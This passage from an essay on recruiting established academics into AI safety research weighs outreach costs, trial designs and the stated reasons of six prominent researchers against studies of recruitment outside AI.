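When it asked for more money, Arkose estimated that another year would cost $300,000, or about $1,000 a call. If the people who skipped the first form benefited as often as those who completed it, each reported acceleration would cost about $1,280 (1,000 ÷ 0.78). If none of them benefited, each would cost about $2,470 ($311,000 ÷ 126).

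Past costs were probably higher. Arkose received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023 and later another $10,000. It expected the first grant to last until May or June 2025. If it spent all of the money, the 311 calls cost about $2,230 each, and each reported acceleration cost between $2,900 and $5,500. These figures overstate the cost of the calls, because the money also paid for setting up the organisation and for a public website of papers, opportunities and researchers.

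Nobody can work out from this what it cost to bring one researcher into the field. When asked whether it had tracked career changes and publications, Arkose replied that privacy concerns made it hard to share particular successes. Even a full list of the people who switched wouldn't be enough, because some would have switched without the call. At $1,000 a call, if one call in a hundred produced a switch that wouldn't otherwise have happened, each switch cost $100,000, well below the Alignment Project's average award of about £450,000. If it were one in a thousand, each switch would cost $1 million, and a funder would do better to spend the money on grants.

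Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard, but most gave little or no explanation for turning it down. Arkose guessed they might fear that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. It had also said its model could fail simply because changing research direction in mid-career might be too much to ask after a single conversation. The rejections aren't good evidence on whether the calls worked, since funders who had seen Arkose's private data didn't publish their reasons.

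### A trial that could compare the two letters

Neither programme had a control group. Some of Gates's interviewees would have done something new in those five months anyway, and the follow-up relied on interviewees' own judgement of what the interview had caused. Arkose's calls took place while AI was constantly in the news, which gave researchers other reasons to get involved.

Neither programme compared different framings. Gates followed roughly the same script with everyone. Arkose changed its pitch to suit the person, and often stressed both the good that safety research could do and the legitimacy of the field, meaning that researchers could publish at top conferences and get funding. Its results therefore can't show whether interest, importance or career prospects persuaded people.

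A randomised trial could test whether the framing affects how many professors take up safety research. The complexity theorist's two letters wouldn't do as they stand, because they differ in content as well as in order. A fair test would use one letter with a paragraph about the puzzle and a paragraph about the stakes, and change only which comes first. Both versions would have the same sender, length, research problem and closing offer, with the problem chosen from each professor's own field. A third group could receive the puzzle alone, to test the interesting-problem framing without the stakes, and a fourth could receive no letter, to show how many professors take up safety research unprompted.

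The researchers running the trial would decide in advance which actions to count, such as applying for a safety grant, giving a student a safety topic or posting a paper on a new safety question. A year later, judges who didn't know which letter a professor had received would look for these actions. They would compare any new project with her earlier work, to avoid counting old research with a new label. The researchers would have to include everyone who was sent a letter, because if they looked only at people who replied, an opening that put off all but the keenest professors would seem more effective.

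Suppose that 5 per cent of professors act after one opening and 10 per cent after the other. Researchers conventionally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number needed in each group is then

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The two terms in the square brackets come to about 0.730 and 0.312, so n is 1.042² ÷ 0.05², or about 435 people in each group and 870 altogether. If Arkose had randomised all 311 of its calls, it could reliably have detected only a much larger difference, such as 5 against 14 per cent.

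Cold letters would need a far larger trial because few people answer them. If 2.3 per cent of recipients respond, as with Arkose, and 15 per cent of those act, as in Gates's follow-up, about 0.35 per cent of letters lead to an action. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 6,700 people in each group. There may not be that many established academics with relevant skills, and a failed experiment on that scale would lose much of their goodwill.

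The figure of 435 is realistic for people who have already agreed to talk. A funder could invite professors to a paid conversation with a neutral email like Gates's, and randomise how the conversation begins. At Arkose's estimate of $1,000 a call, 870 conversations would cost about $870,000, plus the cost of recruiting the professors and following up with them. This trial would show which opening leads more people to act after the conversation, but not which one would persuade more people to have it.

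That second question is easy to answer. Distinguishing a response rate of 2.3 per cent from one of 4.6 per cent takes about 990 emails in each group. Arkose was sending enough email to do this in four to ten weeks by randomly assigning each recipient one of two versions.

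## Why particular academics moved into AI safety

Nobody has run a trial of that kind, so the closest evidence is what professors who moved into AI safety have said about why they did. They give five kinds of reason: the stakes, the interest of the problems, fit with what they already knew, money or access, and changes in their own field. Most professors give several of these reasons.

Academics' accounts of why they moved can mislead even when they are honest. Professors who considered safety research but didn't switch rarely write about it, so the reasons that recruits give may have failed to persuade many more people than they persuaded. Suppose that 1,000 professors become alarmed about AI and 1 per cent of them switch to safety, while 20 others find a safety problem that suits them exactly and a quarter of them switch. Ten of the 15 recruits will cite the stakes and five will cite fit,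 although those who found the right problem were 25 times as likely to switch. People also explain their decisions afterwards, often to a journalist, and preventing a catastrophe sounds better than boredom or a salary. Dates are harder to revise in hindsight than motives. If someone believed in the danger for years while doing other research, something besides that belief must explain why they moved when they did.

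### Scott Aaronson

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on the limits of quantum computers. He knew many of the people who worried about superintelligent AI and had been hearing their warnings for more than a decade. In November 2022 he told an effective altruism group at his university that he had long stayed out of AI safety because he hadn't seen how anyone could make progress. He thought the subject offered neither a well-posed mathematical problem nor an experiment that could show a researcher to be wrong.

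He still had no well-posed problem when he announced in June 2022 that he was taking a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, so the dates don't quite fit the idea that he was waiting for someone to present safety to him as an interesting puzzle. He wrote on his blog that he didn't know what complexity theory could contribute and that he had a year to find out. He did have an offer, colleagues who knew the subject, and language models on which he could quickly test an idea.

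Aaronson found his problem after he moved into AI safety. He wanted to mark the text a language model writes so that someone with a secret key could recognise it later, without making the text any worse. A model normally gives each possible next word a probability p and draws one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the last few words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p). Each word is still chosen with probability p, so a reader without the key notices nothing.

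Someone with the key can recompute the r values of the words. These average 0.5 in ordinary text. In marked text, a word that had probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is 0.5. Over 200 such words, chance would move the average of ordinary text by only about 0.02 (0.289 ÷ √200), so the mark is unmistakable. A recited poem can't be marked because the model has no choice of word, so p is 1 and the average r is 0.5, the same as in ordinary text.

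Aaronson's watermarking scheme is elegant theory, but it addresses cheating and propaganda more than losing control of AI. Someone who worries about streetlighting could reasonably count it as an example. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it by August 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it. Aaronson extended his year of leave to two, then won a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group at Texas that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In a talk for the UK institute in October 2025, he still called this work "moonlighting". But a professor who moonlights and hires doctoral students may bring more useful recruits into the field than one who resigns.

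### An economist and a political scientist

Gillian Hadfield had spent decades studying the economics of law and institutions when she was drawn into AI safety by what she calls "reverse nepotism" in *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), a panel discussion that FAR.AI recorded. Her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was thinking about alignment as a graduate student of Stuart Russell's. Alignment resembled a problem she already knew, and their first paper on it together was about incomplete contracts.

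Hadfield could start with her existing models instead of learning to train neural networks, because economists have studied for decades what goes wrong when people reward only what they can specify, and what kinds of courts and norms fill the gaps in contracts. A contract is incomplete because nobody can write down everything that might happen. If a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, the contract won't mention a vase in the way, but the worker goes around it because law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background and may go straight through the vase.

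After that paper, she said, she was invited to "all the cool parties", and AI soon took up almost all her research. She now worries that companies will release so many AI agents into markets and politics that people can no longer rely on how things work. This concern is about the stakes, but she describes it as an economist would, and by her account the fit between AI and her work came before the concern.

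Allan Dafoe spent three years trying to recruit his friend Robert Trager, a political scientist who was on the same panel. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, affected them both. Dafoe changed his research immediately and urged Trager to do the same. Trager, then a professor at UCLA, declined. He didn't doubt that the problem was important, but he thought other people knew more and had a better chance of helping.

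In 2019 Dafoe persuaded Trager to visit Oxford and meet the people working on AI safety. Trager liked them a great deal but disagreed with much of what they told him about politics. Some argued that since nobody had achieved world peace, alignment would need a technical solution. That made no sense to him, because social and technical solutions often have to go together. He decided to enter the field when he found how much he disagreed with the people in it.

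Trager needed to discover that the field was getting something wrong that he knew how to fix, which he did by talking to people for a few days. Neither of the complexity theorist's letters would have shown him this. He had already accepted that the stakes were high, and nobody had given him a puzzle to solve. A recruiter could prompt a similar discovery fairly easily by asking a professor to criticise a safety paper that touches on her subject.

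The other two panellists, David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, came to the subject as students or earlier. Both had read about it online and thought it mattered enough to build a career on. Four people are too few to establish a rule, but their accounts are consistent with the idea that high stakes are enough to persuade someone who has not yet chosen a field, while a professor also needs a reason to think that she in particular can help.

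### Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark

Krueger started graduate school in 2013 at the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was a leader in deep learning. Krueger hoped that researchers there would explain why he needn't worry about rogue AI, but he found that they had never thought about it and considered it silly. Bengio turned to safety a decade later, after the release of ChatGPT. He has since said that he should have seen the danger much earlier, and that he began to wonder whether his young grandson would have a life in twenty years.

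The arguments about risk were much the same in 2023 as in 2013, but Bengio had come to think there was less time. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and other researchers had expected human-level AI to be decades or even a century away, and now thought it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He moved because of the stakes, but he could take them seriously only after his own field had succeeded, and a recruiter couldn't have given him that evidence in 2013.

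Bengio's move into safety was also easier because he could keep using many of his existing methods. At LawZero, his non-profit, he wants to build an AI that estimates how likely different explanations are and doesn't act on goals of its own. The approach draws on methods for learning probability distributions that his group was developing before he changed his mind.

The MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark moved into AI safety earlier. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he recalls a New Year's resolution for 2014 not to complain about anything without first thinking seriously about what he could do about it himself. That year he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Krakovna and others. Krakovna told the panel that AI safety people and machine learning researchers were then very separate communities, and that it took a lot of work just to get them to talk.

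Tegmark first worked as an organiser, a role that relied more on his reputation than on his knowledge of physics. Over the next few years he moved his research from cosmology to machine learning, where he could use his training as a physicist. He and Silviu-Marian Udrescu wrote AI Feynman (2020), a program that recovers a formula from a table of data by looking for features that physicists look for, such as symmetry or a way to split the problem into two independent parts. It found all 100 of the test equations they had taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software had found 71. Tegmark hopes that similar methods will turn what a neural network has learned into something people can read and check. He seems to have chosen the subject because of its stakes, and then worked on problems within it that suited his training.

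### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman's move is the best documented, because he made it on the day he won the Fields Medal. Ten months earlier, he had published his worry in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which classifies the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Its five categories depend on whether the killing was intended by a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Every possible case falls into at least one of them.

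For the category without any intention, Critch and Tsimerman imagine robots that gain legal rights and eventually do nearly all the work and buying in the economy. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. The paper is structured like a mathematician's case analysis but contains no theorem, and it deliberately offers no solutions. They wanted to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask how.

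Critch is an old friend of Tsimerman's from maths camp. In 2016, Critch gave mathematicians a page of open problems and left the justification until afterwards, because he believed they would work on whatever interested them. But when he wrote with Tsimerman, the most distinguished mathematician he is known to have worked with on AI risk, they wrote about the stakes.

But when the paper came out in September 2025, Tsimerman was still working intensely on mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he had realised about two years before the award that he was close to a Fields Medal and had let himself become obsessed with it. He posted 11 papers in 2024 and 2025, and gave up enjoyable side projects for work that would impress other mathematicians. He spent several months on a dense calculation in number theory even though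 he thought AI might kill everyone.

Two things changed in the next ten months. In January 2026 he learned that he had won. He had been in this position before, at 16, when he got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and retired from competitions because he could only spoil his record. Nichols quotes the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, who said that mathematics has no larger award. Tsimerman would have had much less to gain from another prize-seeking paper, and so much less to lose by stopping.

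The other change was that AI started to prove research results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry that Tsimerman had once tried to solve. He told Quanta that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students who weren't interested in AI, because he feared training them for a career that might not exist. In an interview with the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, he predicted that mathematics would stop being a profession.

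This matters more to Tsimerman than it might to others because he loves to solve hard problems and to be the first to do it, and a machine that always got there first would spoil that. Many mathematicians talk about truth and beauty, but he told Quanta that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". In May he wrote on X that many people mainly enjoy mathematics as problem solving, and might not want to do it any more if that disappeared.

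The prize and the progress of AI help explain when he left, but the stakes better explain why he chose safety. If he had only wanted something new, he could have gone into finance, having been an intern at the trading firm Jane Street, or joined one of the companies that build AI to do mathematics, where there would have been plenty of hard problems. He had also already written about extinction by the time he left.

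In *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me*, he told the physics journalist who writes the newsletter Ultracold that he felt compelled to move because the risks were so great, though he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics. The notes to his interview on the podcast TOE, ten days after the medal, describe him as grieving even as he leaves. He is the clearest counterexample to the claim that top researchers choose topics because the topics are interesting rather than important. Comparing his joy in the two fields is a little unfair, though, since he expected the joy of mathematics to go as well.

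AI safety partly suits the way Tsimerman likes to work. He has always liked to learn a technique in one area and apply it in another where nobody uses it yet, which he calls "the golden goose". He hopes that mathematicians can help to explain how systems of many AI agents behave, and prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) describes his move as a leave of absence from Toronto. Aaronson also took a leave of absence, and a professor who can come back takes a much smaller risk than one who resigns.

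### Inside a company or outside

Tsimerman thought an AI lab was the best place to do this work. OpenAI can also pay much more than a university, but people seldom volunteer money as a motive, so his silence about it is weak evidence either way. Bengio shares his view of the stakes but came to the opposite conclusion about where to work. On October 8, 2026, less than three months after Tsimerman's announcement, he published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A letter about the danger may well influence a professor, but the recruiter can't be sure whether it will lead the professor toward an AI lab or away from one.

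Many mathematicians disliked the choice as well. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that some at the congress where Tsimerman received the medal saw it as a betrayal, or thought him naive to expect to change OpenAI from within. Some said the medal had been a mistake, and others objected that his predictions would frighten young people away from mathematics. He answered that he wanted to break a taboo on saying true but scary things. Even Geordie Williamson, who had helped organise the Sydney programme on the mathematics of AI safety, called Tsimerman's departure sad.

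Field-builders often hope that one famous convert will make the subject respectable and bring others along. These reactions suggest that whether this happens depends on how the convert makes the move. A mathematician who joins an AI company while predicting the end of her colleagues' profession seems to be abandoning them, unlike one who takes up a safety problem at her own university.

Tsimerman told a reporter the next day that he was trying to direct as many people as he could into AI safety "because I have some publicity on me now," according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By September he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose advisory panel Gowers joined. The institute has $10 million from Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester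 to learn from the people who build the most advanced models, according to Hemmadi (2026), *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

A professor can be away for at most about a semester without giving anything up, and the visitors will get the access that Tsimerman joined OpenAI to get. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes the institute's plan to publish without waiting for peer review. This may help the field move quickly, but it could also leave visitors with little to show their departments.

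In his public appeal to mathematicians, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) goes beyond the warning that moved him and argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology precisely and rigorously. His argument is about what mathematicians can contribute, and Trager had doubted for three years whether he himself could contribute.

### The reasons side by side

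The table sorts what the six have said, or what their work shows, by kind of reason.

| | Stakes | Interest | Fit | Money or access | Change in own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Knew the case for years without moving | Wanted a well-posed problem | Found one after he arrived | Paid leave at OpenAI, models to test | None given |
| Hadfield | Came later | Resembled her own questions | Incomplete contracts | Introduced by her son | None given |
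| Trager | Accepted for three years without moving | Enjoyed the people and the argument | Saw errors about politics | Visit to Oxford | None given |
| Bengio | Main reason | None given | Earlier work on probability | None given | AI advanced much sooner than he expected |
| Tegmark | Main reason | Long-standing | Physicist's methods | None given | None given |
| Tsimerman | Main reason | Less than in mathematics | Proofs about AI agents | Wanted to work inside a lab | AI overtaking mathematicians |

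None of the six describes taking up a puzzle without knowing its purpose and coming to care about safety afterwards. This is some evidence against the purest version of the interesting-problem framing, though such people would be hard to find. A logician who proved a theorem about FairBot and went back to logic wouldn't appear on a panel about how she came to alignment. The six are also unusually prominent, and their accounts are easy to find partly because they make good stories.

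Aaronson and Trager are more informative than the others because they said no for years while accepting, or at least knowing, the argument that AI safety is important. Then someone offered each of them a way into the field. Their cases support the view that the stakes alone seldom persuade a professor. They are also evidence against leaving the stakes out when recruiting, since both men already knew them when the offer came.

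### The push from mathematics

AI's success at mathematics has unsettled many people, but far fewer have moved into safety research because of it. The four Fields medallists of 2026 had all heard about this success, but they gave different answers when asked what they would do next. One planned to keep working on differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, one had no idea, and Tsimerman was going to OpenAI. Yu Deng, another of the four, expects AI to handle technical details while mathematicians supply the theories, and thinks mathematics will still be a joy.

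Ken Ono, a number theorist, had a shock similar to Tsimerman's. In an interview with Physics Today, he said he was depressed for two months after seeing a model do what he called his "bread and butter". It had read all his papers, and he wondered what future he had in science. He later trained AI to do mathematics. Such a shock can therefore lead a mathematician to help build more capable systems, the outcome that people worried about safety least want.

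Others have responded by resisting AI. In August 2026 the mathematician Max Weinreich published a case for total opposition to AI in mathematics and called on colleagues to use their authority against its development. Naomi Sweeting, a new assistant professor at MIT, has a policy of not using AI and wants graduate students to know they don't have to either. Such people might be receptive to a recruiter's warnings about AI's dangers, but they may not want to spend their time studying the systems they object to.

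Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious than their seniors because they are less established. At the congress in Philadelphia, a Scientific American reporter informally polled doctoral students on whether they would push a button to stop AI from doing mathematics, and they split roughly evenly. They all expected AI to keep getting better at mathematics, and one said this would make it harder to become a mathematician.

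Anxiety of this kind may drive someone out of academic mathematics without leading them into safety research. Students are also a poor guide to how professors will respond, because a postdoc who loses hope of a permanent job has to find something else to do, whereas a tenured professor keeps her salary and her teaching however many theorems AI can prove. Williamson doubts that universities will need many fewer people to teach mathematics. The professor risks losing the pleasure of research and perhaps its purpose, but she can put up with that for a long time without changing topic.

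A professor's department could make it easier for her to move into AI safety. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) includes AI safety among the aims of the partnerships they want with companies and governments. They also concluded that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing fast, and that academic incentives must change accordingly. If hiring committees took that to include safety research, a professor could give a student a safety topic and worry less about who would hire the student afterwards.

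## What moves scientists and other skilled people outside AI

We can't tell from the stories of six prominent professors how hard it would be for an ordinary one to change topic, or which invitation she would respond to. Researchers outside AI have better data on both questions. Some have tracked thousands of scientists as funders offered them money for new topics, and others have randomly varied the wording of a recruitment advertisement and recorded who applied. None of them studied AI safety, so a recruiter needs some argument for applying each result to the complexity theorist.

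### The price of a new topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also invites applications on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction. He compared each call with the earlier papers of about 140,000 scientists, using software that scores two texts as similar when they share many rare topics. This let him estimate how much the decision to apply depended on the money and on the topic's similarity to the scientist's earlier work.

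Similarity mattered much more than money. The average scientist had about a 0.055 per cent chance of answering any given call. In a version of the model that accounts for bigger funds attracting more rivals, Myers estimates that increasing the money by one standard deviation raised that chance by 0.04 percentage points, while increasing similarity by one standard deviation raised it by 0.175. The effect was concentrated among the closest scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

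Myers illustrates the distances with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a near move. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV) in rhesus monkeys is one standard deviation further away, about as far as the average NIH applicant moves between projects. Developing a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses is one standard deviation further still. Myers estimates that the virologist would want about four times as much expected funding to choose the SIV project over the dengue project, even though both test a vaccine in the same species.

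An early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of that step at an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change her research by 30 per cent, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. If moving researchers into alignment cost as much as moving biomedical scientists to new topics, the Alignment Project's average award of £450,000 would mostly attract people already close to the subject.

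Myers also measured the grants' effects by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A professor who wins one safety grant may therefore return to her old subject soon after the money runs out.

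The dollar figures probably don't carry over to mathematics. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, while a complexity theorist needs little besides time, students and people to talk to. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps in the research they funded. Scientists may have left those gaps because they disliked the topics, in which case an ordinary change of topic would cost less than Myers estimated. But alignment was a gap of this kind for years, so this bias may make the estimate more relevant to alignment.

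The greater weight that scientists give to a topic's closeness to their own seems more likely to carry over, because specialised knowledge is as slow to acquire in mathematics as in virology. This is a problem for both letters. Scientists responded mainly to whether a topic was near their own, even when the topic was as plainly important as brain tumours in children. But they already knew that such tumours matter, so we can't tell from Myers's data how a scientist reacts when she first learns that something is important.

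Grants nearly always pay scientists to produce results, and Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays them simply to change focus. The semester in California that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute plans to offer professors would come close to doing that. A grant's length may matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) described hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features to a nationally representative sample of academics. Only those with tenure said they would take more risks if a grant were longer. Stated intentions predicted little in Gates's interviews, but these suggest that long grants suit tenured professors better than their junior colleagues.

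### What a scientist loses by moving

A professor who accepts the money still has to worry about how other researchers will receive her new work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this for about 26 million papers. They compared the journals that each paper cites with the journals that its author had cited in recent work. If a and b are the two lists of citation shares, written as vectors, the size of the move, or pivot, is

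pivot = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one with no journals in common scores 1.

Suppose 80 per cent of the complexity theorist's recent references are to a complexity journal and 20 per cent are to a logic journal. If she writes a paper on debate protocols with 60 per cent of its references to the first and 40 per cent to the second, her pivot is 1 − 0.56 ÷ (0.825 × 0.721), or about 0.06. If she instead writes about training language models, with 20 per cent of the references to the complexity journal and 80 per cent to a machine learning journal, her pivot is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.76.

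Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest.

People who have run out of ideas may be the most likely to change topic, which would produce the same pattern even if moving carried no penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher and looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas. One was the Covid-19 pandemic, when many scientists left their usual topics to work on a suddenly urgent problem. Covid papers drew more citations than others on average, but those by researchers who had moved furthest did worse than other Covid papers.

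The pandemic is also a rare case of many scientists moving to an important problem. They did not need persuading that the danger was real, and money, journal space and public attention all increased at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the shift to the problem's importance alone. A professor who reads a letter about AI risk has to take much more on trust.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer thought the work underexplored the benefits of pivoting and suggested other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards. If papers on unfamiliar topics take longer to find readers, early citation counts will overstate the penalty. Averages also hide exceptions, such as the physicists who followed Schrödinger into biology. And citations are a poor measure of a safety paper's usefulness, since a theorist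 could solve the problem AI developers need solved and still get few citations. The penalty is therefore better evidence of what academics give up by moving into safety than of what the field gains.

Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reports that Dashun Wang, who led the research with Benjamin Jones, says researchers who want to switch fields should anchor their new work in their old field. A recruiter who followed this advice would offer the theorist the debate problem and leave training language models to someone else. That would protect her record, but the recruiter would be choosing her problem based on her past work rather than the needs of AI safety.

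### Paying for freedom

Scientists also accept lower salaries for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers, and compared the salaries offered to the same person. Comparing different people would be misleading, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Firms that allowed publication offered 25 per cent less on average.

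Firms can also benefit from letting their scientists take part in open science. Stern points out that it can be a "ticket of admission" to other people's discoveries, and a firm that profits from those discoveries may share the gain through higher wages. That would shrink the pay gap between open firms and others, so the biologists may value open science even more than the 25 per cent gap suggests.

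Advocates of the interesting-problem framing and people who emphasise careers can both cite this result. Freedom to choose a topic lets a scientist follow her curiosity, but publications build her reputation and make it easier to return to a university. A professor already has the freedom that the biologists were paying for. A recruiter who gives her a fixed research problem, or a company that restricts what she can publish, asks her to give up some of it.

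The 25 per cent is also an average over people who differ a great deal. In *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach later asked doctoral students close to the job market how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing. The answers varied widely, and some students needed no extra pay. A recruiter can't assume that a particular professor shares the usual tastes of her profession, though professors have at least chosen a career in which people publish.

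Curiosity may affect how well people work as well as which job they take. In data on more than 11,000 scientists and engineers in industry, Sauermann and Cohen found that a desire for intellectual challenge was more strongly associated with innovation than a desire for pay was, even among people who put in similar effort. The finding supports the belief that curious recruits do better research, though scientists may enjoy hard problems because they are good at them.

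### Postcards about police work

Knowing what scientists like doesn't tell us what to write to them. The best experiments on recruitment messages come from public services. American police departments usually appeal to a wish to serve. This seems reasonable, because helping people in the community was the top reason 1,194 serving officers gave for joining, according to The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019).

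Elizabeth Linos, who studies public-sector recruitment, tested different recruitment messages in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and published the results in 2018. She randomly assigned residents to receive no postcard or one of four, which stressed service, impact, the challenge of the job or its career benefits. The Behavioral Insights Team reports that 0.21 per cent of people who got no postcard applied, compared with 0.32 per cent of those who got the service postcard, which the team judged no better than sending nothing. The challenge and career postcards each roughly tripled the application rate, and Linos found no observable loss in the quality of applicants. These two postcards had a larger effect on people of colour, making them more than four times as likely to apply.

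The officers' reasons for joining were therefore a poor guide to what would attract anyone else. People who want to serve may apply without receiving a postcard. The People Lab's *Evidence based strategies for hiring a strong and diverse workforce* (2022) similarly says that repeating the usual appeal keeps attracting the same kind of candidate. Bengio, Tegmark and Tsimerman all gave the stakes as their main reason for moving into AI safety. If professors resemble police applicants, another letter about the stakes will mostly reach people who would have come anyway, while one that presents the work as a puzzle or a career might bring in others.

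However, people in Chattanooga already knew that the police serve the public, so they learned nothing new from the service postcard. A proof theorist may never have heard a careful argument that AI is dangerous. The challenge postcard appealed to people who wanted a demanding job, which is closer to telling a professor that few others could do this work than to sending her an open problem.

The postcards were also meant to affect only whether people applied, which is the first step that *Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) lists. The later steps include performing well and staying in the job.

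### Careers and community in Zambia

An experiment in Zambia followed recruits through to the results of their work. In 2010 the government created a post for health workers in remote villages, who would visit households and refer people to clinics. It wanted two workers for each of 167 communities in 48 districts. Officials worried that advertising a civil-service career would attract ambitious people who didn't care about their neighbours. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this by putting up different posters in different districts.

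One poster read, "Want to serve your community?" The other had the line "gain skills and boost your career" and listed better-paid jobs that applicants could rise to, including nurse and doctor. The posters had the same layout and entry requirements. Everyone the government hired then heard the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so any later difference in work between the two groups should come from who had applied, not from what they expected to gain.

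The career poster attracted applicants who were more able on average but less concerned with helping others, as the officials had feared. But the top applicants were more able and just as concerned with helping others, and the selection panels hired them because they chose mainly on ability. These recruits made 29 per cent more household visits than the recruits from the other districts and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30 per cent more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 per cent.

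The explanation is the applicants' alternatives, which the American Economic Association also stresses in its summary of the experiment. Suppose the post is worth 3 to everyone, and the satisfaction of helping is worth between 0 and 6, depending on the person. People apply if the total is at least as good as their best alternative. The most able applicants will have alternatives worth 9, and they apply only if helping is worth the full 6 to them. If the post also offers a career worth 2, the most able applicants will have alternatives worth 11, and helping must still be worth 6 to them. But someone with an alternative worth 4, who previously applied only if helping was worth at least 1 to them, will now apply even if it is worth nothing to them.

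Like the most able applicants, a successful professor has excellent alternatives. If she applies for a safety grant that pays less than her other work would, she probably cares about the subject, even if the announcement emphasized money. This should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that large grants will attract only careerists.

The panels in Zambia could recognise ability, however. Ashraf and colleagues' reasoning implies that choosing applicants at random might have produced a worse trade-off between ability and concern for others. Yudkowsky doubts that alignment funders can tell good work from bad, and if he is right, career appeals would enlarge the pool of applicants but no one could pick out the best. The setting was also very different. The recruits were villagers with few other routes into government service, and neither poster offered an intellectual puzzle. Few recruits advanced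 in the way the career poster advertised, and by 2019 only 5 of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training.

### Mixed motives at West Point

Most real invitations mention both the puzzle and the stakes, so recruiters might worry that the two interfere with each other. The usual evidence for such interference comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Researchers there asked 11,320 entering cadets how much various motives had influenced their decision to attend (Progress Focused, *How different types of motives affect performance and growth*, 2014). *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) compared these answers with the cadets' later careers. It distinguished internal motives, which concern military service itself, from instrumental ones, such as getting a better-paid job afterwards.

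Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to become officers, to be promoted early and to stay beyond the five years they owed the army. These links were weaker among cadets who also had strong instrumental motives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation*, cadets who had strong motives of both kinds were less likely to graduate, and those who became officers were less likely to stay past the five years.

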